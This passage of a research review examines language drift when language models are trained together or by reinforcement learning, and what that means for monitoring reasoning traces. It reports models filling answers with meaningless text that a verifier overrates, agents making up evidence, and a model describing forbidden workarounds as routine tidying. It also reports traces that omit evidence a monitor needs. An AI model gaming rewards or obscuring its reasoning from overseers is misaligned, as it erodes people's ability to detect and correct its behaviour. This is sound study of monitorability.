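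$$\nabla_{\theta_p} J = \mathbb{E}\big[(R-b)\,\nabla_{\theta_p} \log \pi_{\theta_p}(m \mid x)\big] \qquad \nabla_{\theta_s} J = \mathbb{E}\big[(R-b)\,\nabla_{\theta_s} \log \pi_{\theta_s}(y \mid x, m)\big]$$

Suppose the planner writes "Multiply 12 by 3, then add 5" with probability 0.8 and "12 3 5 go" with probability 0.2. In ten attempts, it sends the full plan eight times, and the solver gets six of those right. It sends the short plan twice, and the solver gets both right. The average reward is 0.8. With that as the baseline, each success counts as +0.2 and each failure as −0.8.

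The full plan's total is 6 × 0.2 − 2 × 0.8 = −0.4, and the clipped plan's is +0.4, so the update favours the clipped plan. In a simple model where one parameter controls the choice of wording and the step size is 5, the clipped plan's probability rises from 20 to about 23 per cent. The same batch also makes the correct solutions that the solver produced from the clipped plan more probable, so the solver becomes slightly better at following it.

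The two failures may have been slips in the solver's arithmetic, but the team reward still penalises the planner's wording. Even if the solver succeeds 80 per cent of the time with either wording, it will get both clipped plans right in 64 per cent of such batches. This luck should even out over many batches, but the solver is learning in the meantime, so a wording that happens to earn more reward early can become easier for it to follow.

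If the planner and solver share weights, both updates change the same parameters. The two-word game gives an idea of the effect. Let a single number $u$ be the probability that the model follows English, both when it writes and when it reads. Then

$$J = u^2 + (1-u)^2, \qquad \frac{dJ}{du} = 2(2u - 1)$$

English prevails if $u$ starts above one half, the same threshold as for two separate agents that start out alike, but the slope is twice as steep. Although real models do not tie reading to writing this closely, the calculation suggests that sharing weights speeds up a change without altering its direction.

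In *ReMA*, Wan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained planners and solvers of this kind. On a small set of problems, a version in which both roles shared weights and were updated at once learned noticeably faster than one with separate weights. This fits the calculation, but the researchers compared only the versions' accuracy, not their language.

### A team that learned to keep quiet

*Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Sarkar, Xia and colleagues, 2025) uses a version of the game Among Us. One of the five players is secretly an imposter who kills the others, called crewmates. When a player reports a body, the survivors each write two short messages and then vote on whom to eject. The crewmates win if they eject the imposter or finish their tasks.

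The researchers used no human examples of the game. They trained crewmates to win, to identify the imposter from the discussion, and to send messages that helped other crewmates identify the imposter. Before and after each message, every living crewmate estimated how likely each player was to be the imposter. The speaker's reward was the change in the total probability they assigned to the real imposter. If three crewmates' estimates go from 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4 to 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, the speaker's reward is 0.5. Crewmates trained this way won about twice as often as those trained with the game's own reward alone.

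During development, when the KL penalty was too weak, every model trained by reinforcement learning began writing random tokens instead of natural language within a few rounds of training. The models also stopped improving at the game, so this looks more like a collapse than a useful code.

A useful convention did appear when all the crewmates learned together. They sometimes learned to send blank lines, so that only the imposter spoke, and then voted out the speaker. In other runs they all waited in the starting room and voted out anyone who left. The crewmates won nearly every game with these strategies until the imposter learned to respond. Sending blank lines made speaking a sign of the imposter without changing what any word meant, so a person who joined such a team and reported a murder would presumably have been voted out.

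Sarkar and colleagues solved this problem by freezing one crewmate so that it did not follow the others' changes in strategy. They also found that players used the tokens meant for game actions in conversation. To prevent this, they trained the models to keep predicting the game's written descriptions of events.

The final agents wrote English, but they sometimes made up evidence. Naming a player also tended to turn votes against that player. In one published sample, a player called Red writes "I am Player Orange", and the group then votes out Orange. A person would probably take Red's message for a mistake. Teammates that respond mainly to names might treat it as an accusation, which would be pragmatic drift, but the message could also be ordinary confusion in a small model. The researchers did not test which explanation was right, count how often the language broke down, or have people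 play with the agents.

### Short, empty and repetitive messages

Park and colleagues trained models to discuss questions in mathematics and logic. After training on ANLI, a test of judging whether one statement follows from another, three models scored 72.0 per cent on school mathematics problems after three rounds of discussion, compared with 64.0 per cent for untrained models. In a separate check, trained models did no better than untrained ones when they answered alone, so they had apparently learned to make better use of each other's answers. This skill carried over to mathematics, but all the models in the discussion had gone through the same training.

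The models' first answers were too short, so the researchers penalised answers of fewer than 50 tokens. On ANLI, some models then filled the space with meaningless text, so the researchers added a check for genuine reasoning. They also penalised repeated tokens and text after the final answer. The reward came from the verifier, and the models may have found text that it overrated, so these faults are not clear evidence of a code between partners.

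Strange sentences are also hard to interpret without a comparison from before training. In one example, a trained model solves a problem correctly and adds "Reward reasoning validates as concise completion computation completion". In another, an untrained model outputs a made-up verifier score of 0.932 for its own wrong answer. Sullivan and Koller also find strange text in the reasoning traces of models trained alone, so training with a partner isn't necessary to produce it.

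The planners and solvers in *ReMA* did slightly better on mathematics than single models trained by reinforcement learning. When they exchanged several messages per problem, the results depended heavily on the limits on message length and number of turns. With some settings, the model repeated itself at length or sent empty replies. In another experiment, the planner could break a problem into parts, rewrite it or pass it on unchanged. In a pair of 1-billion-parameter models, the planner soon passed every problem on unchanged, which avoided penalties for badly formatted output. A planner with 8 billion parameters adapted its choice to the difficulty of the problem. Wan and colleagues suggest that separating the two roles makes the output easier to interpret, but they report no test of this with readers.

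In *SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025), one model played both sides of noughts and crosses, a simple form of poker and a bargaining game. This is a poor test of drift between partners because the program passed on each player's move but not the reasoning behind it. The players also had opposite interests, so neither stood to gain from a code that the other understood.

Training could still erode the model's reasoning, which shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost nothing when the researchers did not use a separate baseline for each role. With separate baselines, the model continued to reason and won an average of 59.5 per cent of games against Gemini 2.0 Flash, which it had not trained with, compared with 18.7 per cent for the untrained base model. This shows that the model's moves worked against an unfamiliar opponent, but gives little evidence of whether another model could understand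 its language.

### A case in which a partner reduced drift

In the earliest of these studies, training two models together kept them closer to their original language. In *Coevolving with the Other You*, Ma, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained two copies of GPT-2 Large to complete film reviews in a positive way. The first copy wrote a completion, and the second read it before writing its own. Both received the sum of the two sentiment scores as their reward, and they swapped roles every five rounds.

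After 100 rounds, the pair scored about as well as a model trained alone, but the lone model's KL divergence from the original was more than twice as large. One of the lone model's completions began "marvelous marvelous splendid marvelous marvelous magnificent". The pair's text was less extreme but still ungrammatical, as in "film was highly acclaimed captivating enjoy". Doubling the lone model's size did not reduce the divergence, so the pair's advantage did not come simply from having more parameters. When the copies kept the same roles throughout, both moved much further from the original.

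A classifier scored each text directly, and the second copy could complete a review without the first copy's help, so the pair had little to gain from a private code. The experiment shows that training models together does not always increase drift, but it did not test what happens when one model depends on the other's messages.

The table compares the five experiments. For studies that trained several models, the gain is for one example.

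| Study | Main models | Weights updated | KL penalty | Gain | Evidence about language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarkar and colleagues | RWKV, 1.5 billion parameters | The language model itself | Weight 0.05 | About twice the wins of training on the game's reward | Failures described but not counted |
| Park and colleagues | Phi-3-mini, 3.4 billion | Separate adapters, each under 0.2% of the base model's size | Weight 0.0002 | 64.0% to 72.0% on school mathematics | Faults described, no measure of drift |
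| Wan and colleagues | Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5, 7 to 8 billion | Separate copies in turn, or one shared set | Removed in the version with several turns | 50.2% to 53.1% on mathematics (Qwen2.5) | Repetition and empty replies described |
| Liu and colleagues | Qwen3-4B-Base | One shared set | None in the stated objective | 34.0% to 44.5% on reasoning tests | Length of reasoning measured |
| Ma and colleagues | GPT-2 Large, 774 million | Two separate copies | Starting weight 0.3 | Similar sentiment to a model trained alone | KL divergence measured, sample texts compared |

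None of the five reports an experiment in which people had to act on the messages.

### Should large models drift less?

Large language models have learned English far more firmly than the small networks of 2017 to 2021, so their English should be harder to shift. Sarkar and colleagues offer some indirect support. They trained RWKV models of five sizes to identify the imposter, then measured their perplexity on a standard test of ordinary text. Perplexity rose by 64 and 75 per cent for the two smallest models, but by only 18 to 29 per cent for the three largest. This training did not reward messages, so the figures measure how much English the models forgot, not how much a partner might have changed their English.

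Most of these experiments were also short. *SPIRAL* used 400 training steps, and the film-review experiment used 100. In the small translation game, the collapse under supervised self-play came only after about 150,000 steps. These numbers are only roughly comparable because a step means something different in each experiment, but slow drift could easily have gone unnoticed in such short runs. A weak KL penalty, however, led to random tokens within a few rounds.

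Adapters limit how much a model can change. For a table of 1,000 by 1,000 weights, an adapter of rank 8 learns two narrow tables with 16,000 numbers in total, instead of adjusting all one million. That may make an elaborate code harder to learn, but it does not prevent simple faults. Park and colleagues' models wrote very short answers and repeated tokens even with small adapters. *Multi-Agent Language Models* (Vaithilingam Sudhakar, 2024), a thesis proposal on teaching language models to cooperate, warns of language drift and suggests adapters, frozen layers or a divergence penalty as safeguards, but it does not measure drift.

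Rewarding brevity could increase drift. If the solver understands both plans in the example above, a deduction of 0.01 per word means the clipped plan always scores 0.03 higher. Shorter messages can still be readable, as they were when models were trained to shorten their descriptions for a fixed listener. But a listener that is also learning can adapt to each new abbreviation, and it may adapt faster if it shares weights with the speaker.

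Co-adaptation probably also depends on how much the partner needs the message. In the mathematics experiments, every model could see the question and might solve it without help. In Among Us, each crewmate had seen different events, so the team had more to gain from a convention. This may be why the clearest case of co-adaptation comes from that game, although the model used there was also among the smallest.

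Researchers could easily test for co-adaptation by replacing one member of a trained team with an untrained copy, or with a model from another training run. To rule out a difference in skill as the cause of any drop in performance, they would also need to measure how well the replacement performed with its usual partners.

### Changes in style without training

Agents that talk for a long time may also pick up habits from the conversation without any change to their weights. This is not language drift, although some of the terms overlap. *Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) uses "semantic drift" for output that moves away from a task's original intent. Its figures, such as a fall in task success from 87.3 to 50.6 per cent, are projections from simulated workflows, not measurements of working systems.

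Rath proposes, as one remedy, clearing an agent's accumulated context and restarting from its original prompt. This would also help tell the two phenomena apart, because a habit that came from the conversation should disappear, while one that training put into the weights should remain.

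## Does a single model's written reasoning drift in the same way?

A model's reasoning trace can drift for the same reason as a message between two agents, because RLVR scores only the answer, not the words that lead to it. Several reasoning models mix languages or use familiar words oddly. In a controlled experiment, two of three small models wrote reasoning that was harder to follow after RLVR than after imitation training. The same researchers argue that making reasoning readable must reduce performance, but their proof doesn't establish this.

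### A message from a model to itself

For a question $x$, a trace $z$ and an answer $y$, the expected reward under RLVR is

$$\mathcal{R} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\sum_z \pi(z \mid x)\,\pi(y \mid x, z)\Big]$$

A model's reasoning trace corresponds to the speaker's message in a reference game, and its answer corresponds to the listener's choice. But the same model writes the trace and reads it to produce the answer. If it wrote "add" for every subtraction and subtracted whenever it read "add", its answers and reward would stay the same.

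The writer and the reader share all their weights. In the two-word game, sharing weights made a change faster and did not alter its direction. But the model also has to read its questions, which people usually wrote. A model that always took "add" to mean subtraction would misread many of them, which creates some pressure to keep the ordinary meaning. This protection is incomplete, because a model could learn to read a word one way in a question and another way in its own trace.

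A trace can also matter less than a message does, because a reasoning model always has the question, while the listener in a reference game doesn't know which picture is the target. If the model can answer without the trace, the reward doesn't constrain what the trace says. Sullivan and Koller tested for this in small Llama, Gemma and Qwen models by replacing each trace with one of similar length that the model had written for a different question. In the models trained with RLVR, the swap lowered the probability of the original answer by about 0.9 for Qwen, 0.6 for Llama and 0.4 for Gemma, so these models did rely on the content of their traces.

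### Mixed languages in DeepSeek-R1-Zero

The Chinese company DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by reinforcement learning alone, starting from a base model, one that has had only its initial training on text. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) says the training rewarded correct answers and putting the reasoning and the answer between the right tags. Over 10,400 training steps, accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. The model's written reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages, which the paper links to the base model's training on several languages, especially English and Chinese.

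This training included a KL penalty, but its coefficient was only 0.001. Its anchor also changed to the current model every 400 steps, so the penalty could not hold the model close to its original language.

For the next model, R1, they first collected thousands of examples of readable reasoning for the model to imitate. They then added a language-consistency reward:

$$R_{\text{language}} = \frac{\text{number of words in the target language}}{\text{number of words in the trace}}$$

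A trace of 1,000 words with 100 in the wrong language scores 0.9. The effect of this lower score depends on the other answers to the same question, because GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the standard deviation. Suppose all 16 answers in a group are correct, and half of the traces score 1.0 for language and half 0.9. The consistent answers then get +1 and the mixed ones −1, so training strongly discourages mixing. If half of the answers of each kind are wrong, a correct answer gets about +1.1 with a consistent trace and +0.9 with a mixed one, so training reinforces both. The language reward therefore has the most influence on questions the model can already answer.

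The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model with and without this reward. Language consistency gradually declined without the reward and stayed stable with it. The model trained with the reward had comparable results in mathematics but was slightly worse at coding.

*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a study of reasoning in Greek, notes that GRPO tends to pull a model's reasoning back towards its dominant language. It cites an experiment on small models in which rewarding only accuracy reduced language consistency to zero. Adding a consistency term to the reward fixed this without losing accuracy.

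Such rewards address only one symptom of drift. A trace that called every child a "punk" would still earn the full reward, because it would be entirely in English. Mixing languages may not always be drift, since bilingual people do it too, as Sullivan and Koller point out.

### Odd words and shorter traces

OpenAI's models have produced stranger wording. Apollo Research's *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), a joint study with OpenAI, looked for signs that models were covertly pursuing their own goals. According to The Decoder, the models' reasoning traces used words such as "marinade", "overshadow" and "vantage" far more often than ordinary web text does. Some odd words had fairly stable meanings; "watchers", for example, often meant human overseers. Others, such as "illusions", changed meaning between passages and appeared in phrases like "disclaim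 illusions".

A reader who sees enough traces could learn what "watchers" means, much as the listener in the translation game learned "punk". A word with no stable meaning is harder to interpret and may be a verbal habit that carries no information. The comparison with web text also doesn't show what caused the wording. To find the cause, researchers would have to compare traces from the same model before and after reinforcement learning.

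In 2025, Jose removed the illegible passages from models' reasoning traces, and performance fell considerably. Sullivan and Koller infer that the models could use text that people found meaningless. But an illegible passage may also contain a necessary calculation, and losing that calculation could explain the drop. A fairer test would also remove legible passages of the same length, or replace only the strange words. The results for DeepSeek's R1 suggest the opposite, because R1 wrote more legibly and answered more questions correctly once a different company hosted it.

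In OpenAI's 2026 system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, which describes the model's safety tests, Apollo Research found that 0.55 per cent of the tokens in the model's reasoning were in a non-Latin script, 34 times the rate for GPT-5. The foreign words often made sense in the surrounding English sentence, and they were more common when the model was stuck in a repetitive loop.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a test of the model's legibility by the UK government's AI Security Institute. The institute found that Astra's reasoning was more compressed than that of two earlier models and contained more unclear phrases. The reasoning was still generally understandable, and the institute expected some of the unclear phrases to make sense in context. These tests covered single exchanges, and there was preliminary evidence that the reasoning became less legible later in longer tasks.

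The cause is uncertain here too. Forkast, a news site, links Astra's less legible traces to a design called recurrent depth, in which a model repeats some of its internal computation without writing it out. If that is right, the reward is not the only possible explanation.

OpenAI found that a second model reading only Astra's traces was less able to detect misbehaviour than when it read those of the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. This was mostly because Astra's traces were shorter and often left out the relevant evidence, but wording explained some of the gap. In one set of coding tasks, Astra often described a forbidden workaround as ordinary tidying of the code, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol more often described it as getting around a restriction.

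Astra could also write fluent traces that had nothing to do with the question. When a user told it to think about anything except the question, it described sunlight on a wooden desk and then gave the correct answer. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide reasoning it needed inside unrelated text. Developers who monitor traces therefore have to test whether a trace contains the relevant reasoning as well as whether a reader can understand it, and repeat both tests for each new model.

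Other evidence comes from comparing finished models. Roytburg and colleagues collected 84,396 reasoning traces from 12 models on mathematics, science and law-school admission questions. The strongest open models scored relatively poorly on efficiency and on how much their traces helped weaker models. These scores could reflect drift, but also skipped steps or long detours in plain English.

### What RLVR permits

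Sullivan and Koller tried to establish when drift is possible and when it is likely. Their measure of drift, $\mathrm{LD}(\pi)$, is the KL divergence between human language and the model, with human language first, over whole outputs (trace and answer). In their proofs, RLVR is any series of model versions, $\pi_0$ to $\pi_n$, in which the expected reward never falls, and imitation is any series in which the fit to the training text never gets worse.

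The first theorem states that drift under RLVR has no upper limit:

$$\sup \mathrm{LD}(\pi_n^{\mathrm{RL}}) = \infty$$

The proof uses a model that always answers a question by writing the trace people would be least likely to write, followed by the answer most likely to be correct. Mixing growing proportions of this model (one half, two thirds, three quarters and so on) into the original never lowers the reward. But every other trace becomes rarer, so the divergence grows without limit. The proof shows that such a path exists, but it doesn't show that training would follow it.

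By the second theorem, imitation has a finite limit $\gamma$:

$$\sup \mathrm{LD}(\pi_n^{\mathrm{SFT}}) \le \gamma < \infty$$

SFT stands for supervised fine-tuning, or imitation training. The limit in the proof can be very large, because it grows with the largest ratio between an output's probability in human language and its probability in the training text. If one solution is a million times more probable in human language, $\gamma$ is at least about a million nats. The theorem is therefore little help in predicting how two real training runs would compare. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that a particular imitation run can drift further than a particular RLVR run.

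The third theorem concerns the price of limiting drift. For every limit $\varepsilon$, there is a larger limit $\delta$ that allows a higher reward:

$$\max_{\mathrm{LD}(\pi) \le \delta} \mathcal{R}(\pi) \;>\; \max_{\mathrm{LD}(\pi) \le \varepsilon} \mathcal{R}(\pi)$$

None of these results predicts how much a model will drift in practice. Other research suggests that reinforcement learning tends to find solutions close to the original model, which should keep drift small. Sullivan and Koller therefore propose that drift depends on whether the task is new to the model. If the model already has the necessary skill, RLVR can simply make it use that skill more often. If it has to discover new ways to solve problems, it may also develop new ways of writing.

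### Three small models learn school mathematics

The experiment to test this idea used three base models (Llama-3.2-1B, Gemma-3-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B) and GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. Each model learned by RLVR, using the DAPO method, in one set of runs and by imitating worked solutions in another. With five random seeds for each combination, there were 30 runs in all.

Before training, the models often answered a question, then made up more questions and answered those too. The scoring program counted only the last answer, so the researchers also recorded how often the first answer was right, to see how much a model's score could rise just from learning to stop after it.

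Outside models then predicted each final answer from part of the trace. Each legibility figure below is the area between the RLVR and imitation curves, which are plotted against the share of the trace provided. A negative figure means traces were harder to follow after RLVR.

| | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| First of several answers correct, before training | 6% | 2% | 41% |
| Last answer correct, before training | 2% | 1% | 20% |
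| Correct after RLVR | 23% | 12% | 79% |
| Correct after imitation | 32% | 24% | 63% |
| Legibility to outside models, best versions | −0.24 | −0.17 | 0.02 |
| Legibility to outside models, versions with similar accuracy | −0.28 | −0.18 | 0.01 |
| Legibility to copies from other runs, best versions | −0.17 | −0.09 | 0.56 |
| Legibility to copies from other runs, versions with similar accuracy | −0.15 | −0.14 | 0.39 |

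Qwen could already solve many of the problems, and about two thirds of its improvement under RLVR came from learning to stop after its answer. Its traces were as legible after RLVR as after imitation. Llama and Gemma had more to learn, and their traces became less legible. Sullivan and Koller suggest that Gemma drifted less than Llama because it succeeded too rarely for the reward to change its parameters much.

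Copies of Llama and Gemma from different RLVR runs also had more trouble following one another's traces than copies trained by imitation did. This suggests that the copies from each run developed their own habits, as separately trained pairs of agents do. A second model trained on the same problems may therefore not be a good monitor.

The odd wording in the sample traces is much milder than "a punk sitting sitting on on a broken". In one problem, a man takes his new dog to a groomer who charges $100 and offers a 30 per cent discount. Llama wrote, "The total cost of the dog is $100", applied the discount and correctly concluded that the grooming cost $70. In another, Llama wrote 2 fewer than 25 as "2 - 25 = 23", reversing the subtraction but giving the right number. These could be new conventions or careless mistakes that didn't affect the answer. Counting how often Llama used the same wording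 in the same way would help to distinguish them.

The results fit the proposal that new tasks cause drift, but they come from only three models and one set of problems. Qwen also differed from the other two models in ways besides its prior skill at these problems. Training a single model on both an easy and a hard task would be more informative.

The imitation traces may also have had an unfair advantage. They copied the style of the GSM8K solutions, and the outside readers had probably seen many similar solutions in training. An unfamiliar layout could make a trace harder to use even if every word kept its meaning. After RLVR, Llama also often restated the facts of the problem before calculating anything. This could make a trace harder to use too, because a reader who sees only half of it sees less of the calculation.

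### Must readable reasoning cost performance?

Sullivan and Koller conclude from the third theorem that developers cannot limit drift without also limiting reward, and that more capable models will have to drift further. The theorem holds for their definition of drift, but that definition covers much more than language.

The theorem works because a model can earn the highest possible reward only by giving the most likely correct answer every time. People sometimes give other answers, and the divergence becomes infinite when a model gives zero probability to something people might write. By this measure, a model can drift without limit just by ceasing to make mistakes. Sullivan and Koller accept that all the drift in the theorem can come from the answers while the traces stay unchanged.

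They reply that this would still be a change in language. On a problem that people usually get wrong, human-like traces would mostly contain faulty reasoning. If the model followed those traces with correct answers, they could no longer mean what they had meant. But the model could instead write the correct reasoning that a few experts would write, in the experts' own words.

Suppose one person in 100 solves a problem correctly. A model writes correct solutions like that person's 99 per cent of the time and typical wrong ones otherwise. Its drift is

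$$0.01\ln\frac{0.01}{0.99} + 0.99\ln\frac{0.99}{0.01} \approx 4.5$$

A model that writes gibberish 99 per cent of the time and otherwise writes exactly as people do has a drift of $\ln 100$, or about 4.6. By this measure, the model that writes expert English has drifted almost as far.

A KL penalty puts the trained model first in the divergence, and that order would distinguish the two models. If people wrote the gibberish one time in a billion, the second model's divergence would rise to about 20, while the first model's would stay at 4.5. A model that always wrote the experts' solutions would have a divergence of 4.6. Any limit above that would allow perfect accuracy, so the third theorem does not hold for this order.

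Even with the original definition, the theorem does not establish how much a limit on drift would reduce accuracy. In the example, raising accuracy from 99 to 99.9 per cent increases drift from 4.5 to about 6.8, and each further tenfold reduction in errors adds about 2.3. The loss of accuracy could therefore be a tiny fraction of a percentage point or a large amount, depending on the task and the limit. Sullivan and Koller did not test this part of their theory and plan to do so in later versions of the paper.

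The language-consistency reward in *DeepSeek-R1* caused only a slight loss in coding performance and almost none in mathematics, although it has been cited as evidence that readability harms performance. The experiment cited in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* found no loss of accuracy. Jiao and colleagues' method, in which a model takes turns with a frozen copy of itself, also made reasoning easier to follow with little loss of accuracy.

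The finished R1 also scored slightly higher than R1-Zero on AIME 2024 (79.8 against 77.9 per cent) and much higher on competitive programming, but lower on a Chinese mathematics competition (78.8 against 88.1 per cent). R1 had gone through several additional kinds of training, so these scores do not isolate the effect of making its reasoning readable.

Keeping the reasoning in English could still hurt performance on harder problems. Models have a limited number of tokens for each trace, and a compressed private notation could fit more reasoning within that limit than English can. A model might also find a useful concept for which English has no short name. Experiments on models of 7 billion parameters or fewer, with problems that ordinary English handles well, would probably not reveal either limitation.
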